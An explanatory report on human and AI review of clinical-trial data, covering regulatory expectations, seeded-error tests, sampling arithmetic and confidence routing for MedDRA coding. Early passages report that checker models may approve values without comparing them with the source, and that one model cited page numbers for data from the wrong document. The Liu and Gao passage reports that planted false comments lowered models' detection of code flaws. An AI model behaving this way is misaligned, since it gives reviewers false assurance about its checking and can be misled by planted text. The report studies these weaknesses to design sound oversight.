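A second model can compare each value with its source and send disagreements to an expert. It costs little per item, and its checking doesn't get worse with repetition. But it may make the same mistakes as the first model, or approve a value without properly comparing it with the source.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from autumn 2024 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked data that a person had extracted from ten documents for a scoping review, which maps the literature on a topic. The model caught two of the 39 errors the researchers had planted.

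| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication year | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Contents of two columns swapped | 0 of 8 |
| Data swapped between documents | 0 of 10 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 1 of 4 |

The model's feedback even cited page numbers for data that came from a different document. A page citation is therefore not evidence until a person or ordinary software has found the passage. The test was small and deliberately simple, with five documents in each batch and no attempt to optimise the instructions. Nobody seems to have repeated it with a 2026 model, so 5% is not an estimate of current models' performance.

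Telling reviewers to verify content can help them find more errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older language models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content, so they still missed more than three-quarters.

A system that extracted specified details from documents had better results. One model extracted the values, and a second, which saw the document and those values, could pass, fail or replace each one. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first model's values matched the reference 73.3% of the time and the second's 80.5%. On difficult cases, the rate rose from 61.1% to 76.6%. Nearly a fifth of the second model's values still didn't match, so an expert would have plenty left to check.

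Newer evidence comes from computer security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested eleven model configurations on pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The models also received notes about the code, some deliberately false. False assurances that the code contained a safety check lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, partly because the models looked for the check and found it.

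A clinical program might contain the comment "baseline is the last reading before the first tablet" above a line that takes the reading from visit 2. If models treat such comments as they treated the assurances, a model checking the program may accept the comment and miss that the line does something different. Telling the models to treat assurances sceptically didn't work reliably. Verifying each claim in a separate request, then showing the model which claims had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. For another model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

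Ordinary program checks can find errors that a language model misses when it reads the work. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which is about translating mathematics into a formal language, numerical tests exposed many defects that a language model had missed when it checked the meaning. In a clinical trial, recalculating results from the raw data can expose errors in code that two models have approved.

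The order of work also matters. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a procedure in which people extracted the data first, GPT-4 compared their entries with the source papers, and a person settled any disagreement. The AI couldn't bias the original extraction, but people still had to do all of it. When one AI drafts the entries and another checks them, the expert may review less carefully if the two agree. A company can test how far to trust that agreement by planting several hundred realistic errors in a copy of the data and running the checker on it. It would have to repeat the test whenever either model changes.

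## What regulators require of human review

A sponsor can decide which review procedures to use and how much of the AI's output its experts check. American and European regulators expect the sponsor to plan this review, match it to the risk and document it, but none of their texts on trial data specifies a percentage of output to check.

In its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expects companies that use AI to draft or translate product information, such as the leaflet in a medicine's box, to make sure that all the generated text is correct before they submit it. This is the closest thing to a rule that people must check everything, but EMA gives no such instruction for trial data.

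### Checking in proportion to risk

The main international standard for running clinical trials comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The current European edition is EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Its main part took effect on 23 July 2025, and an annex on trials that use home visits, routine care or existing health records will take effect on 15 January 2027.

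Under E6(R3), sponsors should concentrate quality control, including data review, on the most critical data. They should plan the review, base its extent on risk and adjust it as they gain experience in the trial. In the blood-pressure trial, coders might check every proposed term for fainting but only a sample of those for headache. The sponsor should also define in advance what quality is sufficient for the analysis. For medical coding, that is hard to do without stating an acceptable error rate, which the sponsor chooses.

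A sponsor that buys software from a vendor is still responsible for making sure that someone has validated it, which means showing through documented tests that it does what the trial needs. European regulators refer sponsors for more detail on validation, training, security and user accounts to EMA's *Guideline on Computerised Systems and Electronic Data in Clinical Trials* (2023), which remains current alongside E6(R3).

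### Whether the FDA's framework applies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses AI more specifically in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025, and the US health department's database still listed it as a draft on 26 July 2026. The recommendations are not binding.

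The FDA excludes AI that companies use for operational efficiency, such as managing internal workflows or drafting a submission, but only if it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The exclusion probably covers software that assigns queries to data managers, but not software that proposes MedDRA terms, because a wrong term can change the number of adverse events in the trial report. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure whether a use is excluded.

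For AI within the scope of its guidance, the FDA recommends seven steps. The company states the question the AI will help answer, defines the AI's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible for that use, carries out the plan, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough.

The risk depends on how much the AI influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, AI alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In another, AI checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer separately measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the AI has less influence and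 the risk is medium. The FDA doesn't specify the sample size.

To argue similarly that its coding tool has little influence because a coder reviews every term, a sponsor needs evidence that its coders catch wrong terms. The manufacturer measures the vials independently of the AI, but a coder usually sees the AI's term before judging it.

When a person takes part in the process, the FDA recommends that the company test how well the person and the AI perform together, not just how well the model performs alone. The FDA and EMA repeat this point in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), which lists ten principles and says companies should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The principles also call for oversight in proportion to risk, but contain no numbers. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding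 Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they are not formal industry guidance.

### Whether the AI may learn during a trial

EMA's reflection paper isn't binding either, but it is stricter about AI models that change during a trial. In July 2026, EMA still presented the paper as current thinking on its page *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*. EMA treats AI that transforms, analyses or interprets trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial on which approval mainly rests, the sponsor should freeze the models and document them in the statistical analysis plan before locking the database. EMA doesn't accept models that keep learning during such a trial, and a sponsor that wants to modify a model has to consult the regulator about amending the plan.

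EMA is more flexible about safety monitoring after a drug is on the market, where models that classify adverse event reports may keep learning, so feedback loops are easier to use there than in a pivotal trial. It is less clear how EMA would treat a coding tool in a pivotal trial if a coder confirms every term, since the coder makes the final decision. A sponsor that wants to feed corrections back during the trial would be wise to ask EMA first.

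Once a model is in use, EMA expects the company to monitor it against clearly defined thresholds for acceptable performance. It suggests that people might routinely classify a sample of the data by hand for comparison, but again gives no sample size.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or override the output, and to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on it automatically, which the article calls automation bias. But awareness alone may not achieve much. In the trial that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

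Article 14 sets a minimum amount of human review for one use. When an AI system identifies a person remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no such minimum for work that resembles data review.

Most AI for trial data probably falls outside Article 14. The law firm Simmons & Simmons takes the view, in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), that the Act's high-risk rules won't apply to most uses of AI in a medicine's lifecycle. Those rules mainly cover AI in products that need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Coding adverse events for a trial database isn't on that list. But EMA notes that AI for managing an individual patient's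 care may count as a medical device, so a system that adjusted participants' doses would need closer checking. The EU's draft Annex 22 covers AI used in making medicines and their active ingredients.

### What to document for an AI coding tool

Suppose the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial uses a language model to propose a MedDRA term for each adverse event. E6(R3) lists medical coding among the activities that may be needed to finalise the data before analysis, and sponsors should document these activities and follow procedures set in advance. The general texts don't specify how this applies to an AI coding tool, but the main requirements are fairly easy to infer.

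The description of intended use would state that the model proposes one term for each event, that a trained coder confirms or replaces it, and that the nurse's original wording stays unchanged. Under E6(R3), a sponsor shouldn't change data entered by the investigator's team without justification and the investigator's prior agreement. The description would also exclude uses such as deciding whether an event is serious. Because the trial drug lowers blood pressure, the risk assessment should give more weight to confusing dizziness, fainting and low blood pressure with one another than to confusing two kinds of headache.

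The test would use events that played no part in developing the tool, and the report would give the accuracy of the tool alone and of coders working with it. The FDA also recommends confidence intervals for all performance figures. Suppose the sponsor requires 97% of final terms to be right, and coders using the tool get 975 of 1,000 right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 96.3% to 98.3%, so the true accuracy could be below the requirement. The regulators don't decide whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach 97%, so the sponsor has to decide this before the test. If the tool fails and engineers revise it, EMA expects them to test it on a completely new set of events.

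The coders' written procedure would state what qualifications they need, what they see on the screen, which terms they check and when they must consult a medical reviewer. If they check only some of the terms, the file may give a percentage, which the sponsor sets and should be able to justify based on the risk. The sponsor should also be able to explain what would lead it to have more terms checked.

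The audit trail records who did what and when. Under E6(R3), it should include workflow actions as well as data changes, and corrections should be attributable to the person or system that made them. For the woman who was "dizzy on getting up", it might look like this.

| Time (UTC) | Person or system | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April, 09:14:20 | Study nurse | Enters "dizzy on getting up" |
| 2 April, 09:15:02 | Coding tool, version 2.3 | Proposes "Orthostatic hypotension" |
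| 3 April, 13:40:05 | Medical coder | Opens the proposal |
| 3 April, 13:40:52 | Medical coder | Changes it to "Dizziness postural"; reason: no blood-pressure reading |

The version number should identify the exact model, prompt and edition of MedDRA that produced the proposal. If the system stored only the final term, nobody could tell how often coders overruled the AI. But even the full record can't show whether a coder who approved "Orthostatic hypotension" after 47 seconds had thought about blood pressure, although an approval after two seconds would suggest that the coder hadn't.

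The sponsor also has to record each change to the model, the prompt or the dictionary, with the reason and the test results. Abbidi and Gali recommend numbering prompt versions and running regression tests, which repeat earlier test cases to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Under E6(R3), a sponsor making a change should consider the data it has already collected as well as new data. For example, after an update the tool might propose "Orthostatic hypotension" for "lightheaded when standing", where it used to propose "Dizziness postural". If coders accept the new proposals, the same complaint will appear under different terms before and after the update, so the sponsor should compare the coding from the two periods.

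Change control is harder when the language model runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor may withdraw a version before a three-year trial ends, making it hard to keep the model frozen. The vendor may also refuse to disclose the training data and development logs, which EMA may request if the AI could substantially affect a regulatory decision. Routine coding might not have that much effect, but it could if approval depended on how often the drug made people faint.

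### Whether there should be a number

A fixed percentage would not suit every task. Checking a tenth of the terms for headache may be enough, but checking only a tenth of the program that calculates the main result would be reckless. The right amount also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which can change with every new model. ICH took more than eight years to replace the previous revision of E6, so a percentage in the guideline could be out of date for most of the time the guideline was in force.

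A quota can also favour a less effective review. Suppose 300 of 10,000 terms are wrong. Company A's coders glance at all 10,000 and correct 60 errors. Company B's coders study the 3,000 riskiest terms, which contain 200 of the errors, and correct 160. Only Company A would comply with a rule requiring complete review, even though it leaves 240 errors and Company B leaves 140.

The argument for setting a number is that without one, a company under pressure to finish can choose the amount of review that suits its schedule and call it risk-based. Its records may show that a qualified person approved every term, even if that person spent two seconds on each. An inspector who thinks checking 5% of the terms is too little has no official figure to cite. Wójcik and colleagues note that hospitals taking part in trials similarly lack a way to decide how much human oversight an AI tool needs, what records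 to keep, and how an inspector could reconstruct a decision that the AI influenced.

This is a serious objection, but a minimum share of output to review wouldn't stop approval from becoming a formality, as Company A shows. Regulators would do better to require each sponsor to state the highest error rate it will accept after review, and to show by measurement that its reviewed data stay below that rate. They are already close to asking for this. Under E6(R3), sponsors should define sufficient quality, and the FDA's draft recommends testing the person and the AI together. Regulators could make the requirement explicit without setting one error rate for all tasks.

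## How many outputs to check, and which ones

A sponsor that has set a maximum error rate can estimate how much expert review it needs to stay below it. The final error rate depends on the AI's error rate, the share of output that experts review, how many errors they correct, and how many correct items they make wrong. No regulation supplies these numbers, so the sponsor has to measure them on its own data.

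### What is still wrong after review

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and *s* the share that experts review. The reviewed outputs are chosen without regard to how they look. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that a reviewer finds and correctly fixes an error in a reviewed output. The false-correction rate, *f*, is the probability that a reviewer makes a correct output wrong.

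A share *e*(1 − *s*) of all items is wrong and never reaches a reviewer. Another *es*(1 − *d*) is wrong and gets past one. Reviewers also create new errors in a share (1 − *e*)*sf*. Together these make up the residual error, the share of items still wrong after review:

residual error = *e*(1 − *sd*) + (1 − *e*)*sf*.

The next table applies this to 10,000 outputs when experts review all of them and spoil one correct item in 200 (*f* = 0.5%).

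| AI error rate | Detection rate | Wrong before review | Errors missed | New errors | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 400 | 80 | 48 | 128 |
| 4% | 40% | 400 | 240 | 48 | 288 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 50 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

If over-reliance halves the detection rate, review still helps, but much less, leaving 288 outputs wrong instead of 128. In the last row, review introduces more errors than it corrects. The reviewers are as good as those in the first row, but they have only 50 errors to find and 9,950 correct outputs they might wrongly change.

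Reviewing an item improves the data on average only if the expected repair, *ed*, is larger than the expected damage, (1 − *e*)*f*. The two are equal when

*e* = *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*).

With these reviewers, the break-even error rate is 0.005 ÷ 0.805, or 0.62%. This rate does not depend on the share of items reviewed, and reviewing half of the items does half as much good or harm as reviewing all of them. If the detection rate falls to 40%, the break-even rate rises to 1.23%.

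These rates are invented, and studies of data review seldom report *f*. A company can measure *f* by adding outputs known to be correct to the review queue, just as it can measure *d* with seeded errors. It would need many such outputs, because at a rate of 0.5%, a reviewer would spoil only about five in 1,000. The formula also counts every error equally, but a sponsor might reasonably accept two new errors in headache terms in exchange for finding one missed case of fainting.

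Having a second person confirm each correction lowers the break-even error rate substantially. Suppose this person blocks four in five false corrections but also one in 50 good ones. The false-correction rate drops to 0.1% and the detection rate to 78.4%, so the break-even falls to about 0.13%. Of 10,000 outputs, 96 remain wrong instead of 128 when the AI's error rate is 4%, and 21 instead of 60 when it is 0.5%. The second person checks only 368 changes in the first case and 90 in the second. They should see the two competing terms without knowing which came from the AI. This step can't catch errors that the first reviewer missed.

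### What a random sample can show

Before a sponsor leaves some output unreviewed, it needs evidence that the output's error rate is low. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* random items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 299 items, this is just under 5%. So if a random sample of 299 items contains no errors, the sponsor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The sample needed is roughly 3 ÷ *p* items, and is almost the same for a batch of 10,000 outputs as for a million.

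This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they detect only 80%, finding no errors supports a limit of 1% ÷ 0.8, or about 1.25%. A limit of 1% would then require a larger sample.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free items needed, if reviewers find every error | If they find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

A rule that allows no errors in a sample of 299 items rejects good batches too often: a batch with an error rate of just 0.2% has a 45% chance of failing. Allowing up to three errors in 773 items gives the same protection against a 1% error rate and passes the good batch about 93% of the time.

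The sponsor has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance. For example, a sample of 473 items can contain one error and still support the 1% limit. But if a manager starts with 299 items and adds 174 more whenever the first sample contains one error, a batch with a 1% error rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Researchers often choose a sample size for a different purpose, which is to estimate accuracy within a given margin. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of information extracted from hospital discharge summaries, used the standard formula

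*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *m*²,

where *a* is the expected accuracy and *m* the margin. With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of six percentage points, this gives 171 cases for each section of the summary. Three doctors compared the extractions with the source text and found accuracy between 92.2% and 99.8%, depending on the section. Such a sample can distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. It is too small to show that fewer than 1% of cases contain an error, because even 171 flawless cases would support only a limit of about 1.7%.

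When the acceptable error rate is very low, the definition of an error matters as much as the sample size. In the pilot in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, the two coders disagreed on 12% of terms, but on only about 5% at a higher level of the MedDRA hierarchy. A sponsor can't show that fewer than 0.1% of terms are wrong until its coders agree on which differences count as errors. The coders' sense of difficulty was also an unreliable guide to where the errors were, because the 8% of coding that a medical committee judged inaccurate was in cases the coders had considered easy.

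### Random items and uncertain items in one study

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* used a random sample and a sample of doubtful items. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, of the company Banting Health AI, tested systems that extract details such as eligibility criteria and visit schedules from trial protocols. To get reference answers for 23 protocols, they used OpenAI's GPT-5. For each data element, it compared three candidate answers with the protocol, one from a person and two from older models, then gave a final answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

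Two experts checked some of GPT-5's answers, which served as the reference answers. They divided the 40 elements with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35. Both also checked 24 elements drawn at random from the rest and confirmed them all. These checks don't measure the accuracy of the extraction systems.

The experts found all 24 elements they checked correct, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 12%, or about 15% if they would have noticed only 80% of the errors. The paper estimates that its reference answers are about as accurate as those from fully manual, double-blind annotation, but 24 elements are too few to establish this. The best extraction system scored 87.8% against the reference answers, and errors in those answers could account for some of the missing 12 points.

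The experts overturned 5 of 40 low-confidence elements (12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 26%). Reviewing these elements was worthwhile because it found five errors, while reviewing the random sample found none. But 12.5% is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because these were the elements on which GPT-5 was least confident.

To estimate the overall error rate, the researchers would have to weight each group by its size. In a dataset of 1,000 elements, for instance, the 40 doubtful ones would contribute 5 errors, and the other 960 could contribute from none to 113, based on the upper limit of their error rate. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.5% to about 12%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the confident answers. Checking another 40 doubtful elements would find more errors but barely narrow the range.

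The same paper gives some idea of where review is worthwhile. Thirteen clinical research coordinators extracted information from one protocol unaided and from another by correcting the output of an earlier version of the system, built mainly on GPT-4o mini. Their median self-reported time was 150 minutes unaided and 90 minutes when correcting the output. The paper also gives that version's scores without human review.

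| Type of information (scores out of 100) | Coordinator alone | AI alone | Coordinator with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event definitions | 46 | 78 | 76 |
| General information | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Eligibility criteria | 97 | 78 | 94 |
| Treatments | 56 | 69 | 67 |
| Site requirements | 49 | 46 | 50 |
| Schedule of visits | 66 | 71 | 69 |

Review raised the AI's score by about 17 points on eligibility criteria, the one category in which coordinators working alone were far better than the AI. In the other five categories, reviewed output scored within about four points above or below the AI alone. Small differences mean little here, because each figure for the coordinators rests on only 5 to 11 tasks, the AI's scores cover nearly all 23 protocols, and a language model did the scoring. Asking the same coordinators to check more of the site requirements would probably not raise accuracy,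 and those fields need a better system or reviewers who know more about them.

### Letting confidence decide

Confidence routing means sending outputs with low confidence scores to an expert and accepting the others with little or no review. If a share *q* goes to experts, with an error rate of *e*₁, and the accepted outputs have an error rate of *e*₂, then

residual error = (1 − *q*)*e*₂ + *q*[*e*₁(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*₁)*f*].

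Routing works well when *e*₁ is much higher than *e*₂, because experts then spend their time where there are errors to find and have fewer chances to spoil correct items.

A threshold is easier to choose if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right. A set of 7,300 terms with a calibrated score of 99% should contain about 73 errors. An overconfident tool might give the same score to terms that are right only 90% of the time, and about 730 errors would then go unreviewed. Badly calibrated scores can still be useful if wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones, but the company then has to measure the error rate above its threshold with a random sample instead of taking the scores at face value.

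Even a well-calibrated tool makes some errors with high confidence. A coding tool might propose "Orthostatic hypotension" with 98% confidence whenever a patient feels dizzy on standing, because medical texts so often mention the two together. Raising the threshold to 99% would send these terms to the coders, but might also send them thousands of correct headache codes. If 7,300 accepted terms include 50 such errors, a random sample of 299 will contain about two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none.

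The most relevant test of routing used data from real trials. *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding system developed at AstraZeneca and tested on 22 trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. ALIGN assigns medical history terms to MedDRA groups and drugs to ATC codes, an international system that classifies drugs by the organ they act on and their chemical and medical type.

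ALIGN first collects candidate codes by searching the dictionary and asking a language model. In a separate request, a model checks each candidate against its official description and discards those that don't fit. The remaining codes become a multiple-choice question, with "none of the above" as an option, and the model's probabilities for the answer letters serve as confidence scores. Seedat and colleagues chose this format because language models may be poorly calibrated over whole answers but tend to be better calibrated on a single short choice.

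The system then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is low when one option dominates and high when several are about equally likely. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08. A drug with probabilities like the second set would be among the first sent to a person for review.

With GPT-4o mini, ALIGN assigned the right detailed ATC code to 72% to 73% of distinct drug entries. In a simulation, sending the most uncertain 30% of entries to people raised accuracy to about 90%, assuming people coded them all correctly.

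The published figures imply that of 100 entries, about 27 were wrong at first and 10 were still wrong after 30 entries were sent to people for review. Those 30 therefore contained about 17 errors, roughly twice as many as 30 random entries would have. All 10 remaining errors were among the 70 entries accepted without review, so one in seven of those was wrong. If people repaired only 80% of the errors sent to them, overall accuracy would be between 86% and 87%.

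ALIGN did better on common drugs, coding 86% to 89% correctly before any review. Common drugs make up 80% of all drug records, so accuracy per record would be higher than accuracy per distinct entry. ALIGN also scored higher on MedDRA, with 87% to 90% correct at the most specific level tested, but this task was easier than coding a patient's own words. The inputs were already standard MedDRA terms, and ALIGN only had to place them in the right higher groups.

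Two older systems for coding diagnoses show that the share of items coded automatically reveals little by itself about how many errors go unchecked. *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (2016) reports that 79% of diagnoses scored above the chosen threshold, and that the codes for these had an F-score (the F1 measure) of 97.4%. *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence* (2017) reports 82% above the threshold, with an F-score of 80%. Both papers propose using these codes without manual checks. If the F-scores are close to plain accuracy, 10,000 diagnoses would yield about 200 unchecked errors with the 2016 system and about 1,650 with the 2017 one.

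Agreement with an independent source can be a better basis than the model's own confidence for deciding which outputs to check. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese scheme that reimburses home energy improvements. GPT-4o read each applicant's invoices, and software compared the extracted values with those the applicant had entered. Where they matched, the system showed reviewers that no check was needed. On 200 test samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of field checks, and 88% of outputs were accurate, with few critical errors.

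In a trial, software could similarly compare an AI-extracted start date with the date a nurse had entered separately. But agreement is little evidence of accuracy if the nurse copied the date from the AI. Skipping checks may also save less time than expected. Reviewers could skip three-quarters of the field checks, but their productivity rose by only 20%, perhaps because the remaining checks were the slow ones and the reviewers had other work to do on each application.

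### Faster checks and checks on whole datasets

The time each check takes also limits how many outputs a company can check. *A Human-in-the-Loop Validation Interface for Scalable Quality Assurance of OMOP Databases* (Sterckx, Farokhshad and colleagues, 2026) describes software for checking information extracted from medical records into the OMOP research format. The software shows reviewers one type of data at a time and lets them expand the surrounding text from a sentence to the whole document. Reviewers checked 86 items an hour, compared with 16 on an earlier dashboard. At those speeds, checking a sample of 299 takes about three and a half hours instead of nearly 19.

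The software can pick items for review by how common they are, how uncertain the system is about them, or how much they differ from one another. These methods find errors efficiently and cover varied material, but the company still needs a separate random sample to measure the error rate.

The software also applies one decision to a whole cluster of similar items, which cut the number of annotations needed for representative coverage by 70%. However, a wrong decision also applies to the whole cluster. If a reviewer wrongly accepts "Orthostatic hypotension" for one of 40 variations on "dizzy when standing", all 40 are accepted. Sterckx and colleagues, who work for the data company LynxCare, report gains in speed but not how many errors reviewers missed with either tool. Checking a few random members of each large cluster individually would be a sensible precaution.

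Checking individual values can miss problems that appear only when someone uses the data. Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, explains that an error of a few days in a date can put events in the wrong order, and that errors too small to matter in one variable can add up across several. Cohen works at Flatiron Health, which developed a framework called VALID to address such problems. VALID compares each variable with expert abstraction, runs automated checks for inconsistent or implausible data, and tests whether analyses of the AI-extracted data reproduce results from human-abstracted data or outside sources (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*).

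*Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied VALID to data on 373,524 patients. For the comparison of variables, two people abstracted each record in test sets of 349 to 500 patients.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 for first diagnosis and its date | 2.1% lower for the model than for human abstractors |
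| F1 for spread of the cancer and its date | 2.1% lower |
| F1 for response to hormone treatment | 0.5% lower |
| Patients with more than one line of treatment for hormone-sensitive metastatic cancer | 3.3% higher than in the human-abstracted data |
| Median survival after one first-line treatment | 25.3 months, against 24.4 in the human-abstracted data |
| Median survival after one second-line treatment | 15.8 months, against 15.9 |

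A few hundred patients are enough to estimate accuracy for the whole dataset, but not for small subgroups. If 2% of patients take a particular drug, a test set of 500 will include about ten of them. Even if all ten records were correct, the error rate for that drug could be as high as 26%. Estevez and colleagues recommend calculating accuracy separately for demographic subgroups, and Cohen notes that accuracy may also differ between drugs. The test set therefore needs extra patients from the subgroups that matter, not just a larger general sample.

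Similar survival curves are reassuring, but errors can cancel out. When the program took the baseline from the wrong visit, for example, the errors cancelled out in the difference between drug and placebo. A new trial also has no known result to reproduce. The closest substitute would be to run the AI on data from a finished trial and check whether its tables match the published ones. That would test the programs and mappings fairly well, provided nobody had used that trial to develop them.

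### A plan for one trial

Suppose the blood-pressure trial has 10,000 adverse events, and the sponsor requires at least 97% of terms to be right in each routine group. Before starting, coders assign terms to a random set of past events without seeing the AI's answers. The results suggest the tool is wrong on about 4% of terms, though the error rate varies widely between groups.

The sponsor treats serious events as critical. It also includes any event that might involve dizziness, fainting, falls or low blood pressure, because the drug lowers blood pressure. Software identifies these events from both the nurse's original words and the AI's term. The AI might miscode "blacked out on the stairs" as an eyesight problem, and software that used only the AI's term would then leave the event out of the critical group.

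The next table uses the detection rate of 80% and the false-correction rate of 0.5% from the earlier example.

| Group | Terms | Wrong before review | Terms reviewed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,200 | 96 | All | 25 |
| Other, low confidence | 1,500 | 240 | All | 54 |
| Other, high confidence | 7,300 | 64 | 440 at random | 63 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 3,140 | 142 |

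Reviewing all 10,000 terms would leave 128 wrong instead of 142. The 6,860 extra reviews would take about 80 hours at 86 terms an hour. They would remove only about 14 more errors because the error rate in the high-confidence group is 0.88%, not far above the break-even of 0.62%. If the lighter workload of reviewing only the first two groups let coders detect 90% of the errors there, about 108 terms would remain wrong, fewer than after full review at the usual pace.

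The sponsor could put some of the saved time into the critical terms, where 25 errors are probably too many. A second coder could code all 1,200 without seeing the AI's term. If the two coders' misses are independent, the number of errors missed falls from about 19 to about 4. This takes 1,200 more reviews, plus the time to settle differences, and removes about as many errors as the 6,860 reviews of routine terms would.

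The random sample from the high-confidence group is used to measure the error rate, so coders choose their own terms before seeing the AI's. If they find no more than five errors in 440 terms, the sponsor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the terms in the group are wrong, assuming coders detect 80% of errors. A group with a true error rate of 0.88% would pass this test about 91% of the time. But if tests with seeded errors show that the detection rate could be as low as 63%, the sponsor could conclude from five errors only that fewer than 3.8% of the terms are wrong, and would need a larger sample or better reviewers.

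Experts also review every critical value outside coding that AI extracts or converts, including the dates of the first and last tablet, the baseline and week 12 blood pressures, and deaths. They check every line of the data mappings, and two programmers independently program the main results. Sampling rows can't replace these checks, because a random sample of 299 rows has a 55% chance of including none of the rows affected by a faulty rule that applies to 0.2% of them.

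### When to widen the review

If reviewers find a sixth error in the sample, the high-confidence group has failed. Correcting only those six terms would be a mistake, because six errors in 440 terms suggest about 120 more among the terms nobody has read, if review catches 80% of errors.

The coders first look for a common cause. If four of the six errors involve the word "giddy", they review every event with that word or a similar one, then draw a new random sample of 440 from the rest. If the errors have nothing in common, the coders review the whole group. They also widen the review as soon as they find one miscoded event that should have been in the critical group, such as a missed fainting episode. The rule for identifying critical events has a gap, so someone has to search the other events for similar cases.

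Researchers have used samples this way without AI. For *Prevalence and Perceived Preventability of Self-Reported Adverse Drug Events*, a survey of 7,099 adults, a second researcher independently coded 10% of the responses. After comparing the results, the team clarified its coding rules and recoded all the cases.

Coders also review more terms after a model update, a new prompt or a new edition of MedDRA. The old sample does not show how accurate the new version is, and a confidence score of 95% may no longer correspond to the same accuracy. The sponsor runs the old and new versions on the same past events, and coders review every term that differs. If 3% of the 7,300 high-confidence terms change, that is 219 terms to review. For new events, coders review every term until a fresh sample from the new version passes the same test. The sponsor then sets a new threshold from those results.

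A new data source needs to be checked separately. If hospitals in another country join the trial and supply 5% of the high-confidence terms, a general sample of 440 will include only about 22 of theirs. Even if all 22 were right, the error rate for that country could be as high as 13%, perhaps because the tool handles translated descriptions badly. The new hospitals would supply only about 365 of these terms, so the sponsor might as well review them all. *Extending the Validation of Accuracy* (Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable step by Flatiron, which extended VALID to British prostate cancer data.

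The plan also has to state in advance when review can shrink again, or a manager under pressure may decide that one week without errors is enough. In this trial, reviewers could switch to checking a sample of the output from a new source or model version once it had passed the 440-term test. They would still check every critical term, however well the tool performed.
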